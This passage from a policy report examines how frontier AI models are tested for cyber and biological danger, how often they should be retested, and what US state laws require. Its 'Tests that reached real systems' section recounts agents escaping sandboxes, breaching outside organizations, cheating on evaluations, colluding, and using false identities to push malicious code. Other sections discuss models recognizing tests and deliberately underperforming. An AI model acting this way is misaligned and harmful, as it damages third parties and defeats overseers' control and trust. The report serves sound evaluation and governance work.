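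The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results make a very large effect unlikely but a moderate one possible. The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced several times.

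Tarn's invented trial, in which 4 of 40 people succeeded without the model and 10 of 40 with it, has the same weakness. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about 7 percent of the time. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, so Tarn could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the success rate rose from 10 to 25 percent.

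Written and computer-based tests give more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The measured benefit shrinks as the test gets closer to physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice when a model is wrong, and that hands-on skills are hard to learn from text.

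A law could require cheap computer-based tests for every model and laboratory trials for those that score highly. But laboratory trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, so a developer that waited for such a result before each release would release very few models.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests are faster because a model can attempt the whole task on a computer, repeatedly. Testers once relied on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a player breaks into a machine to find hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with realistic layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools.

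One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both, with fixed budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

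By May 2026, UK AISI had reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10. These attacks begin after the intruder has gained a foothold in the network, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes, so the scores don't measure a model's ability to break in.

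The ranges are also good for ranking models, which is easier than deciding whether any of them is dangerous. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on the corporate range shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models.

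### What a run of failures proves

If a model completes a task, testers know that it can, but they learn much less if it fails. How much they learn from a failure depends on the number of attempts.

Suppose a model attacks Tarn's mock hospital network 50 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − *p*)^50. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 5.8 percent. Tarn can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the model succeeds less than about 5.8 percent of the time.

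A model that succeeds on 1 percent of attempts has about a 60 percent chance of passing a test that allows no successes in 50 attempts (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). But an attacker who used the same model for 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634).

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance that a model with a 1% success rate fails them all |
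|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 60% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |

Testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 0.1 percent. Whether that many attempts are worthwhile depends on how much time and money an attacker loses with each failure. A failed laboratory procedure takes days and uses up materials, so a 1 percent success rate may be of little use to a novice. A failed intrusion into a hospital's network may cost a few dollars, and the attacker can then try another hospital. A law could reasonably require more attempts in a cyber test than in a biology trial, and let a regulator set the number.

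Partial success rates are also imprecise when measured over only a few attempts. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and in 3 of 10 according to UK AISI's later figures. Chance could easily explain the difference. A score of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

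More attempts cost more money. At 100 million tokens each, 299 attempts would use about 30 billion tokens. UK AISI has published a tool that can reduce spending by repeating a test only until the result is precise enough. Testers can also learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. A model that stops at step 22 of 32 is much closer to success than one that stops at step 2, although both count as failures under a pass-or-fail score.

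Running more attempts doesn't fix a bad setup. If a tool that the model needs is broken, the model will fail all 299 times for that reason, and the calculated bound won't measure what it could do with a working tool. The bound also applies only to the network that Tarn built, and a different hospital's network might be easier.

### Why a low score may be too low

Weak elicitation is the most common reason a test understates what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks involving tools, better elicitation changed the results far more than switching to a newer version of the model. When UK AISI raised only the token limit on its ranges, from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent and showed no sign of leveling off. Anyone with the money could do the same, since it takes no special skill.

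Developers may still set tight limits. In one of the biology tasks used to assess Mythos 5.1, the model had a million tokens and two hours of tool use. The *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the human experts in the comparison had two to ten times the resources. It recommends that Anthropic raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or explain why the current level is enough. This is a good remedy because nobody has to prove that elicitation was perfect. If the score is still climbing at the largest budget, readers can treat it as a minimum. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its own results as a conservative lower bound on what more elaborate methods might achieve.

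Another problem is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for their scores to distinguish them. On one laboratory-automation task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for models that use tools, two models had perfect scores in all ten runs. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have also saturated UK AISI's cyber tests. A saturated test can no longer provide evidence that a model is safe, because a model that barely reaches the maximum gets the same score as one that is far more capable. It also can't show that either model is dangerous, because the tasks represent only part of what causing harm would involve.

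Developers have to keep writing harder tests as models improve, and they don't always keep up. According to the *Review of the CB risk determination*, Anthropic had apparently added no new automated test for its higher biological threshold since May 28, 2026, although it had released more capable models. It then had to rely mostly on its human testers. A law that named a particular benchmark would make this problem worse.

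Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, correctly identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. The paper adds that the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Testers who counted only unprompted mentions would have thought that the newer model recognized tests less often.

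A test result can be misleading in either direction if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), co-written by UK government researchers, points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. In a capability test, the main worry is that the model will deliberately underperform. Evidence that it recognized the test doesn't prove that it did so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured.

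Evaluators have begun to respond to the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. For GPT-5, METR used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because models don't always write down what drives their answers. It makes sense for evaluators to report how often a model seemed to recognize the test and to treat a low score with more suspicion as that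 rate rises.

### Tests that reached real systems

Thorough elicitation can make a cyber test itself dangerous. Testers take a capable model, remove its safeguards and give it a system to attack. They normally run the model in a sandbox, which UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems. In the summer of 2026, three organizations disclosed that models being tested had acted on real systems.

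On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had left their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CSIS, they took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research traced unsanctioned communication among about 1,200 agents between July 7 and 13. The agents had found a way to cheat within four hours, so the evaluation no longer measured what OpenAI intended.

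OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about 1 in 23,500, models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open. In the case that Anthropic described in July as the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic had been able to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

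Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, after a fuller analysis, it had concluded that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted good evidence that the systems were real. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused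 the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm. UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

These cases had different causes. OpenAI's models got out of a sealed environment, Anthropic's went through a connection that nobody knew was open, and UK AISI had opened the connection itself. A rule that required only a sandbox would not have prevented any of them.

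The testers have since changed their conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its cyber tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept a set of practices:

- run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation;
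- check that the sandbox holds and that the task has a solution;
- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the scope.

In some of UK AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, although some agents also did so when they had what they needed. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and finer network controls. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

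### What a law could require of test conditions

A legislature could require much of this without specifying which tests to run. It could mandate isolation by default, a written reason for any exception, a check before each evaluation, and live monitoring by someone with the power to stop a run. These duties should apply to whoever runs the test. Anthropic's incidents happened in a contractor's environment and UK AISI is part of a government, so a rule limited to developers' own facilities would not have covered either.

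A model tested in a sandbox without internet access lacks resources that a real attacker would have, so its score may be too low. Testers can restore some realism by copying the necessary tools into the sandbox beforehand, and they can state what they left out. CSIS thinks that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions, and wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges and controlled biological facilities. Shared facilities would help smaller developers most, since few of them could both build a realistic imitation of a hospital network and secure it.

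The law could also require a record that lets an outsider judge the result. Before the test, the developer would write down its threat model, baseline, threshold and planned number of attempts. Afterward, it would report which version it tested, which safeguards were off, how the score changed with the token budget, and how often the model seemed to recognize that it was being tested. Tarn would have to write that the model failed 50 times and that a success rate of up to 5.8 percent remains plausible, rather than that the model "could not" break into the network. Voluntary reports have fallen short of this standard. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests in which no report met all the review's criteria.

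When a test affects a real system, the tester should have to tell the regulator and the victim quickly, then file a fuller account later, because the first explanation may need revising, as Anthropic's did. If a law exempts a model's behavior during tests from incident reporting, the exemption should end as soon as the model acts on something outside the test.

Drafters should settle these conditions before they require more attempts. A cyber test needs 299 straight failures to rule out a 1 percent success rate. At the rate seen in UK AISI's 122 runs, about 25 of those 299 would include actions against real people or organizations.

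## Why test a model more than once, and how often?

Repeated testing can be useful even if a finished model doesn't change. A test score depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget as well as the model's weights, and its meaning depends on what people can do without the model. If Tarn tests a model in January and leaves the weights alone, all of these other factors could still change by June.

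Developers also change their models more often than they give them new names. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests it can run more often.

### How a fixed model becomes more dangerous

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much a model's capabilities can be improved after its main training ends. It compares techniques that help with different tasks by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a calculator does as well as a model trained with five times the computation, the calculator's factor is 5. Most of the techniques studied had a factor above 5.

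| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training computation | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts and math | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompt to think step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
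| Agent that splits up tasks and learns from mistakes | More than 10 on coding | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on math | About 0.05% | 200 times |

These techniques are cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so a technique that used 0.1 percent as much computation would cost about $50,000. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

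These figures are rough estimates of past gains. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also apply only to certain tasks. A calculator, for example, does little for a model's chemistry. Today's reasoning models already think step by step, so their first test score includes the gain from doing so. More recently, UK AISI found a gain of up to 59 percent when it gave models ten times as many tokens. If the price of computation falls by a factor of ten, an attacker can get that many tokens for the old price.

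Fine-tuning and new features can matter more than a larger budget. Davidson and colleagues mention one project that connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesizing chemicals. Testing the same model in a chat window would not have shown what it could do with that hardware.

Safeguards can weaken too, because people keep looking for ways around them. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that attacks the company's own biological-weapons filters. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed the combined findings of the bug bounties run between April and September 2026, and in October it declared the goal met. A developer with such a system can retest its safeguards far more often than it can repeat a laboratory trial.

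Safeguards can fail without an attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for those chats over 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in a periodic risk report in August 2026 and downgraded the verdict it had reached in February. Under a rule that required a new assessment only when a model became more capable, Anthropic would have had no reason to revisit that verdict.

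Changes outside the developer can also make a model more or less dangerous. If hospitals repair the flaws that Tarn's model can exploit, the model becomes less dangerous to them. If a supplier starts selling cheap automated laboratory equipment, a model that only gives good instructions becomes more useful to a poisoner. A retest may therefore justify looser or tighter restrictions.

The first round of testing is sometimes inconclusive. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person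 guiding each step.

### How much can change between tests?

If an ability doubles every *d* months and a developer tests every *T* months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between tests. With a doubling time of four months, that factor is about 2 for tests 120 days apart, 2.8 for tests 180 days apart and 8 for tests a year apart.

The four-month figure is only an assumption, but UK AISI's results give a rough measured rate to replace it. With the same token budget, the average number of steps completed on its simulated corporate network rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026. That is about two and a half doublings in 18 months, or one every 7.1 months.

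| Time between tests | Growth if ability doubles every 4 months | Growth at the rate implied by UK AISI's results |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 180 days | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| One year | 8.0 times | 3.2 times |

The second rate is crude because it uses only the two ends of the range and treats all steps as equally hard. It also can't continue for long, because the network has only 32 steps. It may be out of date too, since the newer Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, which puts its average at 19 steps or more. A larger token budget could explain part of that jump.

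Both rates describe the best model available at each date. UK AISI's low and high scores came from different models, and nobody has shown that the older one, GPT-4o, itself improved almost sixfold. A single model improves in irregular jumps, through better tools, bigger budgets and fine-tuning. It therefore makes sense to apply a fixed testing interval to the developer's strongest current model, even if it is unreleased. Older models need a new test mainly when something around them changes, such as the tools they can use.

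The right interval also depends on how close the last result was to the threshold. Suppose Tarn's best model in January has a third of the ability that Tarn considers dangerous. If the ability doubles every four months, Tarn's best model will cross the threshold after about 6.3 months. A test at 180 days would come just before the crossing and show a model at 93 percent of the threshold. A yearly test would come more than five months too late. If Tarn's January model had a tenth of the dangerous ability, a yearly test would come a little over a month before the crossing.

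A fixed interval between tests would protect less if progress sped up. At one doubling every two months, 180 days would allow almost eightfold growth. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a threshold for models that speed up AI research so much that a full generation of improvement takes about four weeks. A company that reached that threshold could go through six generations between half-yearly tests.

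### A fixed interval, a trigger or both

A fixed interval is easy to enforce because the regulator only has to check dates, and it can catch gradual changes that no one announced. But a developer could test its current model on January 10 and release a stronger one on January 11. Under a 180-day rule, the next test would be due on July 9, after the new model had been on sale for almost six months. A developer that wanted to delay testing could time its releases this way. A developer that had changed nothing would still have to pay for a full test twice a year.

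Short intervals can also produce worse tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation, and extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The reason for the extension is fair, though a skeptic might see a company relaxing a rule it had just broken. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks before anyone analyzed the results, so a three-month rule can realistically cover only faster tests.

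A trigger would cover Tarn's January 11 release, but someone has to decide what counts as a trigger. If the law requires a test after a "significant" gain in capability and Tarn decides what is significant, Tarn controls its own testing schedule. Tarn may also have to test the model to find out whether it has gained enough capability to require a test.

A numerical threshold for retesting helps only if it measures change from the last fully tested version. Suppose a law requires a test whenever a version is at least twice as capable as the one before. Tarn releases five updates, each 30 percent better than the last. None of them triggers a test, yet the fifth is 3.7 times as capable as the model that Tarn tested (1.3^5 ≈ 3.71). If the law measured from the last fully tested version, the third update would trigger a test.

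Thresholds based on training computation also miss most of the cheap techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey. No trigger tied to the developer's actions will catch a change made by someone else, such as when a stranger publishes a better hacking tool for the model to use.

A law can combine the two by requiring a test at a trigger or after a set period, whichever comes first. This closes the January 11 gap and limits how long a developer can argue about what is significant. But a combined rule can fail if its exceptions are so broad that the set period rarely applies, or if the developer uses a light test to decide whether a full one is due and the model already scores near the maximum on the light test.

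A workable rule would require developers to run cheap automated tests on every release and every few months in between. They would run a full evaluation if the score had risen by a set amount since the last full evaluation, and in any case after a longer period, perhaps a year. The regulator would need the power to approve the cheap tests, replace them when models score near the maximum, and order a full evaluation early. The power to order an early evaluation matters most for changes outside the company, because the developer has little reason to look for them.

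### What companies have promised

In December 2025, METR found that nine of twelve company frameworks addressed when or how often to test. Microsoft's framework had the clearest fixed interval. It called for a screening assessment at least every six months to account for better fine-tuning and tools, then a deeper assessment of any model with frontier capabilities. The South Korean company Naver aimed to evaluate its systems quarterly, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Amazon promised to retest deployed models before major updates.

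Google DeepMind used only triggers. It would assess a model before its first external release and reassess later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google added tracked tiers below its critical levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the following month, includes assessments against both sets of levels. Lower tiers can serve as an early warning that a model may need more frequent tests.

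**Anthropic** has changed its schedule the most. After the move to six months, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no better way to measure them. It promised to check "routinely" whether either condition applied. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a firm commitment to test at least every six months would be better. A reply argued that the policy already amounted to one. A statute should not borrow the policy's wording if readers can't agree on whether it sets a deadline.

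In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that system. The version it listed as current on December 2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. It commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models. Between reports, Anthropic will publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. This judgment replaces the fourfold trigger.

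The new interval also applies to publishing a report, which is different from running a test. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. With six months between reports, the latest one could describe models as they were seven months earlier. If the best models' abilities double every four months, they would now be about 3.4 times as great. An analysis between reports could close that gap, but only if Anthropic decided one was due.

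**OpenAI** has two overlapping policies. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets no fixed interval for testing. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. An internal safety group decides unclear cases. The company was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

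OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, adds a six-month deadline for its most capable models, but only for deciding whether to update a model's report. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception is the easiest to abuse or misjudge, since release dates slip. Without a limit on how often a developer could use it, a model could go unreviewed for months while its successor's release was repeatedly postponed. OpenAI also makes only a weak commitment to run lighter tests at trigger points, saying that it "may from time to time" do so.

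These schedules are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic has published at least eight versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. Much of this rewriting reflects genuine learning, and a legislature would struggle to revise a statute as quickly. But an outsider checking whether a company is testing on time must first work out which version of its policy was in force.

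### Models in internal use

A developer's strongest model may be one it has not released. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an unreleased model, called Model 2, that is more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers were using it heavily to write software and automate engineering work.

Model 2 appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which also describes how the company reviews models before internal deployment. The report raised its rating for one risk, that models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low". SC Media attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models. The public therefore learned something about a model Anthropic had not released, which a rule that applies only at release would not have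 required.

Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analyzed, but it sets no deadline for making that determination. Under the same policy, if Tarn began using a new model internally on March 1 and took until May 15 to decide that the model was significantly riskier, its analysis would be due on June 14, after more than three months of use. A law could close this gap by counting the deadline from the first day of internal use, which Tarn's records would show.

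Even that may be too late for some risks. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation, before any release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. OpenAI was still writing a framework for this documentation. Under the proposal, the first checks would take place during training, when a model's abilities can change from week to week.

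Running a novice laboratory trial at each of those points would be wasteful. Checks during training could focus on whether the model can break out of its environment or deceive its monitors, because those dangers exist before any customer has access. The full set of misuse tests could wait until the developer prepares to release the model, unless it gives many staff or contractors access first.

### Open weights and later discoveries

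If Tarn publishes its model's weights in January, anyone with a copy can use every later improvement in tools or fine-tuning. If a retest in July finds that the model can now guide a beginner through making a toxin, Tarn can't recall the copies.

A retest would still be useful, because other people can act on the results. Software companies could quickly repair the kinds of flaws the model finds, and firms that sell custom DNA could screen orders more carefully. Tarn and its regulator would also have better evidence for deciding whether to publish the next model's weights. But none of this undoes the release, so the test before publication matters more than any retest.

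That test has to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures below the level of capability known to be dangerous. Tarn trained its model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If later techniques improved the model's performance on some dangerous task as much as five times the training compute would, it would perform that task like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Tarn should therefore ask whether it would be willing to publish that larger model.

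The factor is hard to choose. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques. Developers can reduce the guesswork by trying the likely improvements themselves. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for tests to include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights, and says that releasing an existing model's weights may be a reason for new tests.

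A law also has to say when retesting may stop. METR quotes Google DeepMind's commitment to keep reassessing new versions of a model until it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. That works for a model on Google's servers, but a developer can't retire a model that thousands of people have copied. For open-weight models, a better stopping point would be when a clearly stronger open model is available, since most attackers would then switch to it. Before then, simpler comparisons between models could replace some full tests. The Emirati company G42 presumes that its model falls below a dangerous level of capability if it scores worse on relevant public benchmarks than another organization's model that evaluators have definitively cleared. That presumption would need to end if new tools made the cleared model dangerous.

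Governments can share the duty to retest, since the developer may be bankrupt or beyond the law's reach by the time a problem appears. A government can download a model's published weights and run the tests without anyone's permission. It can also test the most popular fine-tuned versions, which the original developer may never have seen.

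## What do the US state laws already passed require?

California, New York and Illinois each require a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, to follow that framework, and to summarize the results when it releases a model. None of the three laws directly orders a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so a developer's legal duty to test depends largely on the testing it promises in its framework.

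### Where the duty to test comes from

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The subject closest to testing is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must also cover the developer's use of outside assessors.

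Legislative staff seem to have thought that Tarn could comply with SB 53 without testing anything. California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* describes a duty to explain "whether and how" developers assess catastrophic risks. ARI argues that a company could even announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

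A page promising nothing probably would not comply. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that such a page is not a framework. But this argument would only rule out an empty document, so Tarn could still rely on its 200-question virology exam.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, explains that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding. Testing schedules that companies wrote voluntarily can therefore become enforceable once they are included in a framework. If Tarn's framework promises a full biological test every six months and Tarn skips one, the attorney general can sue.

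If Tarn promises only that it "may from time to time" run such a test, as OpenAI does for its lighter tests, it can hardly break that promise. The law thus gives companies a reason to replace firm promises with vague ones. Tarn can also withdraw a promise, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. It could therefore drop a test on May 1 and tell the public on May 31.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten subjects but requires a description "in detail". That should make developers' promises easier to check, although the act sets no minimum for the tests. According to ARI, the earlier bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The amended act contains neither requirement. It does create an office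 in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so New York may be able to add some detail without a new statute.

Illinois's SB 315 copies California's wording on assessment. Its main addition is an annual audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
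| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Duty to assess capabilities | Describe an approach and follow it | Describe it "in detail" and follow it | Describe an approach and follow it |
| Due by release | Summary of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |
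| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every 3 months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |

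One million dollars is about half a day's revenue for Tarn, which took in $700 million last year. California's legislators cut their planned maximum penalty from $10 million, and Morrison Foerster reports that New York's amendment reduced its two penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

### What a developer must publish

All three laws let a developer publish its report at the same time as the model, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. The developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version. But the developer decides what counts as substantial, and explains how in its own framework, so it controls when a new report is due.

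The yearly review covers the framework and doesn't require new tests. Tarn could reread its framework every January, find nothing to change, and never retest a model it had already released.

A developer that exceeds the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to publish anything about dangerous capabilities. Even the duty to publish basic facts is weak, because the penalty clauses for these reports cover only large developers.

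The closest these laws come to a quality standard for tests is a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Tarn knew that its published virology score of 58 percent counted refusals as wrong answers, the attorney general could argue that the figure was misleading. Tarn would reply that it had used the scoring method in its framework, and the laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban therefore works best against a developer that hides what it knows, and does little about one that chose an easy test and reported the score honestly.

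New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is more like registration than licensing. Both laws let the regulator decide what information the form requires, so an ambitious regulator might try to ask when the developer last tested each model.

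### Reports on models in internal use

The only recurring report these laws require about the models themselves covers internal deployment. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses the other schedule and only has to communicate it in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state agency must agree to any other schedule.

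The word "any" can mean that Tarn must summarize only the assessments it has made, so it would have nothing to report for a quarter without one. Tarn's framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use. If the framework promises an assessment of every new internal model, Tarn would have to assess each one and summarize the result. Without that promise, Tarn could use a powerful unreleased model for months and file summaries that don't mention it.

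The public will not see these summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators replaced that requirement with confidential summaries and exempted them from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but it will cover safety incidents, not the summaries. New York's law does let its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

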